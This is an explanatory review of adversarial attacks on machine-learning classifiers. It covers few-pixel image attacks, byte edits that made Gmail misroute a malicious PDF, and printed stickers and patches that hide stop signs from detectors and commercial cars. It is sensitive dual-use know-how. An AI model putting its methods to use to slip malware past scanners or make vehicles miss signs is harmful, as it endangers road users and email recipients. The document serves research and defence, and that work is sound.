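Spam filters may well receive enough hostile inputs to justify a robust model, but few of those inputs will be photographs with 20 altered pixels. A bank or a government agency could justify such a model at a much lower rate of attack, because a single successful fraud can cost far more than an ordinary mistake. Raff and his co-authors name both as exceptions to their general advice against robust models, along with companies that supply models to many customers.

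### Medical images and billing

A clinic that sends a scan to an insurer supplies the file, so it can edit individual pixels exactly. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) argues that American healthcare also provides a motive. Fraud is already common there, and some providers practise upcoding, often by finding combinations of billing codes that bring in a larger payment. The paper suggests that upcoding is arguably an attack on the algorithms that set payments. It also predicts that image classifiers could one day decide whether a drug trial has succeeded, with billions of dollars at stake.

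*Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks in ophthalmology, summarises further reasons from the same researchers. Clinics take medical images in a standard way, so an altered image need not survive changes of lighting or angle. Many medical classifiers share the same basic design, which helps an attacker who has to practise on a substitute. Experts also disagree about borderline cases, which makes tampering harder to prove.

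Raff and colleagues object that someone who wants to falsify a diagnosis can alter the patient's written record with far less effort. This objection is good if the attacker is an outsider who first has to break into the hospital's computers, but weaker if the attacker is the clinic, which already has the file and wants an insurer's algorithm to approve a claim. Even then, a dishonest clinic has other easy options, such as submitting another patient's scan.

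A limit on the number of changed pixels makes little sense for someone altering a scan to defraud an insurer. If the insurer can compare the submitted file with the original, even one changed pixel reveals the fraud. Otherwise, nobody can count the changes and the scan only has to look genuine, which a faint change to every pixel would probably achieve better than a few bright dots.

*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that one-pixel attacks worked on nearly every type of medical image it tested, and warns of disastrous consequences for patients. The experiments support the claim that these classifiers are brittle, but they don't show that anyone would attack a clinic this way. Even where the attacks worked on a type of image, they may have failed on many images of that type.

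### Thirteen bytes in a mail attachment

The best evidence that a few exact edits can defeat a working system comes from email. Gmail checks attachments for signs of known malware, identifies each file's type, and sends it to a scanner for that type. One of the programs that identify file types is Magika, a neural network that Google has also published. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika to make Gmail send a malicious file to the wrong scanner. Most of them worked at Google, and they had permission from the Gmail team.

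Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The attack uses the gradient to find influential bytes, tries random replacement values and keeps the one that works best. Changing five bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time when the researchers ignored whether the file would still open. Changing 13 bytes was enough to reach the same success rate on each of seven common formats while keeping the file working. Thirteen bytes is about 0.8% of what Magika reads, about the same share as nine pixels of a CIFAR-10 image.

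Any combination of pixel values makes a valid picture, but one wrong byte can stop a file from opening. The attack therefore changes only bytes that the format ignores, such as comments in a PDF or text stored alongside a picture.

The number of changes also matters more for images than for malware. A person decides whether an altered picture still shows a cat, and enough changed pixels will alter the answer, but whether malware does its damage doesn't depend on how many bytes have changed. Most common formats have room for more than 1,000 such bytes near the start of the file, so an attacker has no reason to stop at 13. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and count bytes mainly to show how vulnerable the network is and to compare defences.

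The 90% figure measures how often Magika misidentifies a file, not how often malware arrives. The researchers describe one complete attack, using a malicious PDF that popular virus scanners had already failed to detect. They edited the file to fool Magika and simpler file-type checks, and removed its extension because Gmail appears to send anything named ".pdf" straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail delivered it to another of their accounts. It opened normally on one version of Linux, but on other systems the recipient might have to restore the extension first.

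The attack was easy to prepare because Gmail used the same Magika weights that Google had published. Keeping a retrained copy secret reduced the success rate of ten-byte attacks from 90% to 35% when attackers used one substitute model, but attackers who trained more substitutes did better. Adversarial training against ten-byte changes reduced Magika's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes pushed it below 90%.

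The defence that Google adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. An attacker without the key can't tell what the network will receive, so edits that work on a substitute network seldom work on Gmail's copy. An attacker with considerable computing power still had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. But the researchers found that changing a large number of bytes could still fool the defended network, even when they chose the changes at random.

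Nasr and colleagues present their method as an alternative to disguising malware, which they consider laborious. Raff and colleagues had argued that disguising malware is easy because ready-made tools called packers do it. Neither group measured the effort of both methods, so it is unclear whether a criminal would have chosen the one Nasr and colleagues propose. Their study does answer a broader form of the objection by showing that a classifier's sensitivity to a few changes can weaken a widely used product.

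### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to protect high-risk AI systems against attack. It names adversarial examples among the threats that technical measures must address "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues call those two words crucial because access differs so much between systems that not every threat applies to all of them.

The article describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err, and Gilmer and colleagues use almost the same definition. The article's description doesn't mention an original image, require the change to be small, or limit how many pixels can change. A disguise or a crudely cropped picture could therefore be an adversarial example, and a company that tested only few-pixel changes would cover a small part of what the article describes.

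These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*) that an amending law had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

### Where a pixel budget makes sense

A pixel budget is realistic if something limits how many pixels an attacker can control. For example, he might have tampered with a few elements of a camera's sensor, or found a software fault that lets him overwrite a small part of an image in memory. Both are possible, but none of the cases discussed earlier resembles them. An attacker who can only place a small logo on a picture is also limited, though he controls a block of pixels rather than scattered ones.

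A budget also makes sense if every change has a drawback for the attacker, as misspelling a word does for a spammer. This is rarely true of pixels, because someone who can edit an image file can change a thousand pixels as easily as one.

Upload filters are the most realistic setting for few-pixel attacks, because the uploader controls the file and often has to keep its content. Researchers limit the number of pixels that can change, but a real uploader can change anything that leaves the picture recognisable. If changing 20 pixels defeats a filter, he can use that attack too, provided he can find the right pixels within the queries he has. But a filter that withstands every 20-pixel change may still fail when he crops the picture or draws a line across it.

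## What happens to changed pixels in files, printers and cameras

Someone who uploads an image controls every pixel of the file, but the classifier seldom receives exactly that file. The website may first shrink, crop and recompress it. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign has even less control, because the ink, daylight and camera lens all affect the pixels the classifier receives. Digital few-pixel tests involve none of these changes, because researchers edit the network's input directly.

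### Resizing, cropping and compression

Suppose a website reduces a picture from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224 by averaging. Each pixel of the small picture is the mean of a 4 by 4 block in the original, so a change to one original pixel shrinks to 1/16 of its size. Turning a mid-grey pixel white (from 0.5 to 1) raises the mean by 0.031, or 8 steps out of 255. That is no larger than the faint changes in ordinary ℓ∞ tests, and it affects only one pixel of the small picture. To turn that pixel white, the attacker has to whiten all 16 pixels in the block.

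In a photograph of 3,000 by 3,000 pixels, each pixel of the network's input corresponds to a block of about 179 pixels, so a one-pixel attack on the input means changing about 179 pixels in the file.

Some programs shrink a picture by keeping one pixel from each block. If the width and height are each reduced fourfold, a randomly placed change has a 1 in 16 chance of surviving, but it survives at full strength. An attacker who knows which pixels the program keeps can change only those. He may also be able to upload a picture that is already 224 by 224 and needs no resizing. If he searches by querying the website, he doesn't need to know how it resizes pictures, because the scores he gets back already reflect the resizing.

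Cropping removes some changed pixels and moves others. A common routine shrinks a picture to 256 pixels across and keeps the central 224 by 224, which cuts off 23% of a square picture. A changed pixel inside the crop keeps its colour but reaches the network at a different position, and some attacks depend on exact alignment. *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017) shows a picture of a cat that a network labels "desktop computer" after faint changes. Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restores the label "tabby cat". At the network's usual input width of 299 pixels, this moves the pixels at the edge by about a third of a pixel. A bright dot is probably less sensitive to movement than a faint pattern, but it can still end up in a different pooling block.

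JPEG compression splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more coarsely for the fine ones. An isolated dot contains a little of nearly every pattern. If it is 127 steps brighter than a flat grey background, it typically adds about 16 to a pattern's strength, and never more than 32. A program that rounds the finest patterns to the nearest multiple of 100 therefore removes them, which turns the dot into a weaker smudge. At high-quality settings the rounding is much finer, and the dot survives almost intact. Many JPEG files also store colour at half the resolution in each direction, which blends a dot's colour with its neighbours'.

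Unlike the median filter discussed earlier, none of these steps is a deliberate defence, and an attacker who knows about them can plan for them.

### How large a sticker looks to a camera

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) point out in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* that an attacker who changes arbitrary pixels of a car's input must already control its camera. They consider an attacker who can change only the objects in front of the camera more realistic. Such an attacker can't choose pixels, because the number of pixels a sticker covers depends on where the car is.

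An object's width in a picture is roughly

width in pixels = focal length × real width / distance,

with the focal length also in pixels. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 75 cm wide and a square sticker 3 cm wide, this gives:

| Distance | Width of sign | Width of sticker | Area of sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 12.5 pixels | 0.5 pixels | 0.25 pixels |
| 30 m | 25 pixels | 1 pixel | 1 pixel |
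| 10 m | 75 pixels | 3 pixels | 9 pixels |
| 5 m | 150 pixels | 6 pixels | 36 pixels |

Even at 30 m, the sticker fills one pixel only if it lines up with the camera's pixel grid. If it is half a pixel off in both directions, it covers a quarter of each of four pixels and changes each by a quarter as much. Blur from the lens or the car's movement spreads the change further. From 60 degrees to the side, the sign and the sticker appear half as wide.

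Colour is also harder to control. Sparse attacks tend to set pixels to 0 or 1, but black ink reflects some light, and white paper looks grey in the shade. If the camera records the ink as 0.1 and the paper as 0.8, the attacker can raise a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to only 0.8 instead of 1. The same sticker will also produce different values at noon and at dusk.

### The first tests with printed signs

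In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that changes in distance make physical attacks on driverless cars largely harmless. They attacked YOLO, an object detector (a network that locates and labels the objects it recognises in a scene). They altered 100 photographs of stop signs with three standard attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances, equivalent to roughly 2 m and 5 m from a full-sized sign.

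| Printed sign | Detected from 0.5 m | Detected from 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast sign attack (one gradient step) | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative attack (20 steps) | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS attack (search for a small change) | 34% | 33% |

The iterative attack more than halved the detection rate at 0.5 m but made no real difference at 1.5 m. However, YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 m, which left little room for the attacks to lower the detection rate further. The test is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of distance than it seems.

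A second set of 30 signs complicates the result. Lu and colleagues altered these to fool a traffic-sign classifier and then showed them to YOLO. From 0.5 m, YOLO detected 47% of the signs altered with the fast sign attack and 67% of the unaltered signs. From 1.5 m, it detected 7% and 30%, so the attack did relatively more damage from farther away. The counts are small (two signs against nine at the longer distance), but Lu and colleagues give the sensible explanation that the patterns made for the classifier were coarser, so the camera could still record them from a distance.

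They also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In the one failure they report, YOLO labelled an altered sign "sports ball" in two frames and recognised it in all the others. They expected that a car could decide correctly by taking a majority vote over many frames. Their evidence on viewing angle is limited to one poster, which YOLO labelled "toilet" from one angle at a distance of about 20 cm.

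All three attacks changed the whole sign, with changes of up to 51 steps out of 255 in the fast sign and iterative versions. None had been designed to work from more than one viewpoint. The experiment supports the claim that attacks of that time didn't keep working as a car drove past the sign. Lu and colleagues left open whether someone could design a pattern that did.

### Optimising over many views at once

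Athalye's post was a reply to that paper and took only five days, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*. He accepted that ordinary adversarial images fail when the view changes, then made one that kept working under random changes of scale and angle. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) describes the method in full and calls it expectation over transformation (EOT).

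An ordinary attack raises the target label's probability for one picture. EOT raises the average of

log P(target | t(x′)) − λ × d(t(x′), t(x))

over many random transformations t, such as a rotation or a change of brightness. Here x is the original, x′ the altered version, and d measures how different the two look after the transformation. The constant λ sets how heavily the search penalises visible changes. At every step, the program draws new transformations, applies them and follows the average gradient.

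The logarithm heavily penalises a pattern that fails from some views. Suppose sticker A gives the target label a probability of 0.99 from 10 m but 0.01 from 20 m and 30 m, while sticker B gives it 0.5 from all three distances. The average logarithm is −3.07 for A and −0.69 for B, so the search moves towards B.

Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs to make a network give each one a randomly chosen target label. They tested each photograph under 1,000 random transformations, and the network gave the target label 96.4% of the time. They then printed two altered 3D objects and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it. The network labelled a turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and recognised it in two. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59 and recognised it in ten. It had always recognised unaltered prints of both objects.

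These objects show that a change of viewpoint doesn't necessarily undo an attack, but the range of distances was narrow. The simulated photographs varied in scale from 0.9 to 1.4, and the program that designed the 3D objects varied the camera's distance by a factor of 1.2. By comparison, a sign's apparent size triples as a car goes from 30 m to 10 m away. Athalye and colleagues say that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object, and that the method is not guaranteed to work outside the chosen range. The turtle is also not a sparse adversarial example, because they altered the colour pattern over its whole surface.

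### Using sparsity to place stickers

The closest link between few-pixel attacks and physical ones is a step in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues first calculated a change that could fall anywhere on the face of a stop sign, with an ℓ1 penalty. As in SparseFool, this penalty concentrates the change in a few places, which shows where the classifier is most sensitive. The researchers marked out areas for stickers in those places, then ran the attack again with changes allowed only inside those areas. This time they used an ℓ2 penalty, which spreads the change over the whole sticker.

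The sparse calculation thus shows where to make changes, but nobody prints the individual pixels it picks out. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) relies on position even more. It uses plain black or white stickers and looks for one place that works on many different signs, so their position is almost the only thing left to choose.

Eykholt and colleagues also had to use colours that a printer can produce. For each colour in the pattern, they multiplied together its distances from all the printable colours, and they used the sum of these products as a penalty. If a printer can produce only the greys 0.1 and 0.9, a grey of 0.5 adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to the penalty, while 0.9 adds nothing because one of its distances is zero. Athalye and colleagues instead treated printing errors as another random transformation, an approach that works even when the colours vary from one print to the next.

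The two groups also disagreed about how to represent the physical world. Eykholt and colleagues combined computer-generated variations with photographs of real signs from different distances and angles, because they thought simulation alone could miss physical effects. Athalye and colleagues objected that taking many photographs for each attack is laborious. Their turtle shows that simulation can be enough, at least for one object under moderate changes in viewpoint.

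Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on stop signs to make classifiers read them as speed limit signs, then photographed the signs from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 m away and up to 60 degrees to the side. Abstract black and white stickers worked from all 15 positions on one classifier and from 12 on another. Stickers that imitated the graffiti "LOVE" and "HATE" worked from ten. All five failures were within about 3 m of the sign, whereas a simple rule about distance would predict failures farther away.

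In a drive towards the sign from about 76 m away, at up to 32 km/h, the abstract stickers fooled the two classifiers in 84.8% and 87.5% of the frames tested, but the researchers had cropped each frame to the sign by hand. With looser, partly random crops, one classifier read 70% of the signs as the intended speed limit and misread 90% in some way. For the other, the figures were 60% and 100%.

### From classifiers to detectors

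Lu's group discussed the cropping in October 2017, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. A 3 cm sticker covers 4% of the width of a 75 cm sign. If someone crops the sign exactly and resizes it to 32 by 32 pixels, as in the experiments of Eykholt and colleagues, the sticker is about 1.3 pixels wide whether the car was 30 m or 10 m away. Exact cropping therefore removes most of the effect of distance, though a more distant sign still shows less detail. A detector can't place its boxes that exactly, so the pattern also has to work when it is off-centre or the wrong size.

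Lu and colleagues then ran YOLO and another detector, Faster R-CNN, on the videos of the stickered signs. Both detected them about as well as ordinary stop signs. This was reasonable evidence that these stickers don't fool detectors, but the pattern had been made for two small classifiers, so the test covered only a transfer attack. It didn't show whether a pattern designed for YOLO would fool it.

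By December 2017, Lu and colleagues had themselves fooled two object detectors. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) reports patterns, including physical ones, that worked on both but required large changes. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes an attack on the detector Faster R-CNN and acknowledges that a person would probably notice the altered sign.

The 2018 paper by Eykholt and colleagues gives the clearest figures. They added random positions and rotations to their method and designed two hiding attacks, which make a detector miss a real object. One covers a whole sign with a poster, and the other adds two rectangular stickers. Both targeted YOLO v2, and the team then ran Faster R-CNN on the same videos. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

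| Attack | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The stickers were less effective outdoors and against a different detector, and the two changes together reduced the rate of missed signs from 85% to 19%. These rates include any signs the detector would have missed without the stickers. Each rate also comes from only 209 to 249 frames of short videos, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the evidence is much weaker than that many separate tests would provide.

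The videos start 9 m from the sign. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in about two thirds of a second, so the experiment provides little evidence of whether the detector would have recognized the sign in time for the car to stop.

This work also shows why physical attackers give up isolated pixels. The earlier version of the method produced speckled patterns, which became less successful as the camera moved away. Eykholt and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Four separate white pixels on a black background have a total variation of 16, because each differs from four neighbours. In a 2 by 2 block, each differs from only two, so the total variation is 8, although the ℓ0 distance is still four. Penalising total variation therefore favours connected areas, which a camera can record from farther away, and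 the change extended the attack's range.

### Adversarial patches

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) wanted a picture that would work anywhere, unlike a stop-sign sticker, which has to be designed for that sign. They used EOT to average over random photographs as well as the patch's position, size and rotation. In their demonstration, a network labelled a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed patch next to the banana, the network changed its label to "toaster", with 99% confidence.

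"Adversarial Patch" attributes this to the way classifiers work. A photograph may show several objects, but the network gives only one label, so it has to pick out the most prominent object. The patch doesn't alter the banana, but it provides much stronger evidence for a different label.

A patch that has to work on every photograph must be much larger than a change designed for just one. Brown and colleagues also tried the printed patch on a phone app whose network they had not used. The patch had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They recommend keeping the printed version within 20 degrees of upright.

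They expected a detector to simply report a toaster next to the other objects. Later patches did more. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists a 40 by 40 cm patch, worn on the chest, that reduced YOLO v2's average precision for people from 100% to 25.5%. Average precision combines missed objects and false alarms in one score. The patch had to be on the person's torso to work.

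Patches can also produce appearing attacks, which make a detector report an object that isn't there. Eykholt and colleagues stuck several copies of a small printed patch on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 3 m. YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. Eykholt and colleagues call this result preliminary, and the attack was more sensitive to the surroundings and to camera movement than their hiding attacks.

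### Marks on the lens and interference with the sensor

An attacker who can reach the camera can alter it instead of the sign. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a sticker with a pattern of dots that goes over the lens. It affects everything in the camera's view, and people who look at the scene notice nothing unusual. A dot that close to the lens is far out of focus, so it appears as a soft, translucent blot many pixels wide. The sticker therefore again changes connected regions, and it changes each pixel only weakly.

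Light can also change what a camera records. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) includes an attack that uses light to create short-lived patterns in driving scenes. Such a pattern leaves no trace on the sign once the light is off, but it has to be bright enough to show up in daylight.

Interference with the sensor comes closest to the digital attack, because the sensor records the original pixel values. But a faulty element doesn't let the attacker set one pixel to any colour he chooses. In most colour cameras, each element records only red, green or blue, and software fills in the other two values from neighbouring elements. Many cameras also detect and replace stuck pixels, and the picture is usually shrunk before it reaches the network. An attacker who could write directly to the camera's memory would avoid these steps, but he would have broken into the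 computer and could replace the whole picture.

### Physical tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now test printed patches from many more positions than in 2017. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), which mainly compares defences, used 30 patches, distances of 3, 6 and 9 m, five light levels and angles from −90 to 90 degrees. The defences did worst within about 30 degrees of head-on, where average precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. This would be expected if a patch works best when it is clearly visible to the camera. The test has 540 photographs, an average of 18 per patch, so each patch was photographed in only a fraction of the possible combinations.

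*AngleRoCL* (2025) tested patches at every degree from −90 to 90 on five detectors, including Faster R-CNN (2015) and the transformer-based RT-DETR (2023). Its physical test was much smaller, with 25 matched pairs of patches, because printing and photographing them takes more work. Even these recent studies mostly use detectors that are several years old, and their results may not apply to the newest ones.

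*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) also moves away from single pixels. It builds patches from superpixels, clusters of neighbouring pixels that share a colour, so that less of the pattern is lost when the camera is far away. These patches beat an ordinary patch at most of the distances and angles tested, but the results were erratic, and the paper suggests that lighting and losses inside the camera also affected them.

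Some of the papers with the strongest claims give the least detail about failures. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) says that detection "completely fails" when volunteers wear its patches in offices and corridors. It also reports high success rates for 24 by 24 cm patches at different distances and angles. A demonstration with volunteers in a few places can show that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work elsewhere.

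Results from aerial images vary more. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites earlier work that measured a detector's confidence in three cars with and without a patch. The patch reduced confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level in a side street, and to 21%, 51% and 75% in a car park. The design that worked best on a computer was not the best one in print, so ranking attacks by digital tests can put the wrong one first.

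*AdvScene* (2026) argues that patches have improved but are still hard to test. A set of photographs covers only a few views, and designing a new pattern for each simulated view gives the attacker an advantage he wouldn't have on the street. The paper instead keeps one patch fixed and varies the view step by step in a computer reconstruction of a real place. This makes results easier to compare, but they are only as reliable as the reconstruction. Until researchers use a common test of this kind, readers can't tell from the success rates reported in 2018 and 2026 whether physical attacks have become stronger.

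### What few-pixel results predict about stickers

A good first check on any digital result is to calculate how large a pixel would be on the real object. When a 75 cm sign fills a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, each pixel covers a 2.3 cm square of the sign, about the size of a small sticker. At 224 by 224, each covers a 3.3 mm square. Zhong and Liu's attack on German traffic signs changed 600 pixels of that size. If someone printed those dots on a 75 cm sign, about 80 of them would fit into a single pixel of the example camera at 30 m, and about nine at 10 m. The camera would average them into something quite different from the attack's pattern, so the attack's near-total success against a standard network is very weak evidence that stickers would work.

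It is safer to conclude from digital tests that a sticker would fail than that it would work. A digital attacker can choose any colour for each pixel and has to fool the network on only one fixed picture, whereas a sticker has to work with fewer colours and from many views. If no change to a 3 by 3 block could fool a network on a 32 by 32 picture of a sign, then a sticker about 7 cm wide that stayed within that block couldn't either. Showing that no change works requires a proof or a very thorough search. Tests that change scattered pixels are a poor substitute, because networks that resisted them still failed against blocks.

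It also doesn't cover the larger stickers that physical attackers use. A 24 by 24 cm patch seen from 5 m covers about 2,300 pixels of the example camera's picture. A network that withstands any change to 20 pixels could still fail to detect a person wearing the patch.

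## What tests on commercial vehicles found

In the first large-scale test of printed attacks on cars already on sale, 28 of 30 attacks failed. The other two targeted the same function of the same car and worked every time. Ningfei Wang, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, led the study, which appeared in 2025 at NDSS, a computer security conference.

### Four cars and thirty combinations

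Many new cars have traffic sign recognition, in which a camera reads roadside signs and the car displays or acts on them. Wang's team didn't have access to the networks inside these cars, so they used transfer attacks. They used three published hiding attacks to design patterns on two surrogate models, then altered stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs with those patterns. They tested four cars at 5 mph in sunlight, with three runs for each combination.

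Of the study's 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car, two succeeded (6.67%). In both, the same car failed to detect a stop sign in all three runs. The papers that introduced the attacks report an average success rate of 51.6%. Three attacks, two surrogates, two signs and four cars would give 48 combinations, but some cars presumably read only one of the two signs.

The 51.6% and 6.67% figures don't measure quite the same thing. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) had already pointed out in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* that papers on hiding attacks usually report the share of video frames in which a detector misses the object. A car on the road captures the sign in many frames, and the pattern was designed to fool a different network from the car's. Some of the drop would be expected for these reasons alone.

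The study also made only three runs per combination, so "every time" and "never" are rough descriptions. A pattern that hides a sign on half of all drives has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding in all three runs, and the same chance of failing in all three. The low speed probably made signs harder to hide than they would be in traffic. At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 m before a sign, compared with 2.7 seconds at 25 mph, so the camera has five times as long to capture it. The tests were done in sunlight and provide little evidence about dusk or rain.

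The sample was also very small. One of the four cars was vulnerable, but even if the researchers had picked them at random from all models on sale, the true share of vulnerable models could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%.

### Rare success and complete success

This study can fairly be read as showing both that attacks rarely work on real cars and that an attack can work perfectly on one, but the two readings matter to different people. Someone who altered a public sign and waited for any car to pass would have failed with most of these patterns. Someone targeting a particular model could rent one, try several patterns on a quiet road and keep one that works. For the car with the vulnerable stop-sign function, that search would be short, because two of apparently six patterns worked. Its maker would still have this problem even though three other cars did better.

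UC Irvine (2025) leaned towards the second reading when it announced the results. It quoted Wang as saying that anyone would need only a computer with a graphics card, free programming tools and a colour printer to foil sign recognition. These are enough to attempt an attack, but most of the stickers his team made this way did not foil sign recognition.

### Cars that store a sign once they detect it

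Wang's team suggests that one major reason for the failures is a design it calls spatial memorization, which it found in three of the four cars. Once the system detects a sign, it stores the sign until the car has passed it, even if the camera loses sight of it. This is sensible because a speed limit still applies when a lorry briefly blocks the sign. It also means that a hiding attack has to work whenever the system could detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once.

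Suppose there are n such moments, each independent of the others, and the attack fools the system at each one with probability p. Hiding succeeds only if all n moments go the attacker's way, so the probabilities multiply:

P(hiding succeeds) = pⁿ

An appearing attack fails only if every moment fails, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore

P(appearing succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the camera has ten moments to detect a sign, a pattern that hides a real sign 90% of the time at each moment hides it throughout only about 35% of drives (0.9¹⁰). To hide the sign on 90% of drives, the pattern must work about 99% of the time at each moment. Driving at a fifth of the speed gives the camera 50 moments, and the 90% pattern then succeeds on only about 0.5% of drives (0.9⁵⁰). A false sign needs to appear only once, so a pattern that produces one just 10% of the time at each moment succeeds on about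 65% of ten-moment drives (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

A maker could protect against false signs by storing a sign only after several detections, but this would help hiding attacks. If the system needs at least three detections in ten moments, the appearing attack's success rate in the example drops from 65% to 7%. The hiding attack's success rate rises from 35% to 93%, because it now succeeds even if the system detects the sign twice.

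The moments aren't independent. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a pattern that works in one will usually work in the next, and glare or a bad angle can spoil a whole approach. Suppose a pattern works at every moment on 80% of drives and at half the moments on the other 20%. Its average is still 90%, but it hides the sign on 80% of drives instead of 35%. The same clustering makes appearing attacks less successful than the formula predicts. The chance of success also changes with distance, so using a single value of p is a simplification.

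Wang's team built measures of success that account for memorization and used them to reassess published attacks. They report seven new observations, some of which contradict claims in the original papers. Such measures can reverse a ranking of attacks. For example, a pattern that hides a sign 90% of the time at each of ten moments has a 35% chance of hiding it throughout. A pattern that always works at nine moments but only 10% of the time at the tenth has a slightly higher average, 91%, but only a 10% chance of hiding the sign throughout.

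Memorization may not explain all of the failures. The cars' networks could also differ so much from the surrogates that the patterns had little effect in any frame, and a test from outside the car can't easily separate the two causes.

### From a missed frame to a missed stop

A car may still stop at a stop sign that its detector misses in most frames. In the 2023 study, Wang and colleagues tested how missed signs affect the rest of a driving system. They printed full-size stop signs with published attack patterns and filmed them at the roadside from 45 m down to 4 m. They measured how often four detectors found each sign at each distance, then put those rates into a simulator, where a tracker, a route planner and a controller drove a virtual car at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

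The strongest attack had an average success rate of 71.2% against its detector, but none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign at any speed where it reliably stopped for an unaltered sign.

The tracker is part of the explanation, because it works like a short-lived version of spatial memorization. With the settings used by Apollo, Baidu's driving software, it starts to track an object after four consecutive detections and drops it only after six consecutive misses. Wang and colleagues also tried a setting that requires 40 misses. If each frame has an independent 90% chance of a miss, the chance of missing the object in every frame is 53% for a given run of six frames and 1.5% for a run of 40.

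The attack also has to work while the car is still far enough away. A car braking at rate a from speed v travels v²/2a before it stops, which is 15 m at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) and 6 m/s². If the tracker is still following the sign when the car is 15 m away, the car can stop, and hiding the sign after that achieves nothing.

The 71.2% figure is itself misleading, as the detection rates behind it show. They come from YOLO v2 and the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues:

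| Distance | Unaltered sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The 71.2% is the average miss rate over nine distance ranges, and the last row combines four of them. Beyond 20 m, the detector also missed the unaltered sign, so each of those ranges added a "success" rate of about 100% that the stickers did not cause. Averaged the same way, the miss rate for the unaltered sign is 66.4%. The stickers added about five percentage points, nearly all within 10 m, where a car at 25 mph can no longer stop in time.

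The position of the sign may also have weakened the attack. Most earlier studies moved the camera straight towards the sign, but here the camera followed the road and the sign stood beside it. When Wang and colleagues copied the original outdoor setup, the stickers succeeded 61.0% of the time, close to the 63.5% that Eykholt and colleagues had reported.

### Attacks designed for the whole system

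Wang and colleagues then showed that attacks can work much better when they are designed for the whole system. Their method, SysAdv, changes how an existing attack is optimized for signs of different sizes.

Earlier attacks gave equal weight to every sign size in a range. But a sign's width in pixels, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, so as a car approaches at a constant speed, the sign stays small for a long time and then grows quickly. The number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s², so the sign is 50 pixels wide in about four times as many frames as it is 100 pixels wide. SysAdv weights the sizes in proportion to 1/s² and leaves out distances at which the car can no longer stop or the detector would miss the sign anyway.

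The two changes together raised the rate of missed stops by about 70 percentage points on average. Against YOLO v5, the newest detector in the test, the improved attack made the car run the stop sign in 10% of runs at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. Each of these figures comes from only ten runs, and the 10% result also needed an extra penalty that made the pattern smoother. Higher speeds help the attacker because the car has to start braking farther away, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide.

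For simplicity, the simulation treats frames as independent, as the formulas above do. If a detector misses the sign in 60% of frames at a given distance, the simulator drops each detection at random with a 60% chance. Real misses tend to come in long runs, which cause a tracker to discard an object, so the simulation may have somewhat understated the effectiveness of the original attacks.

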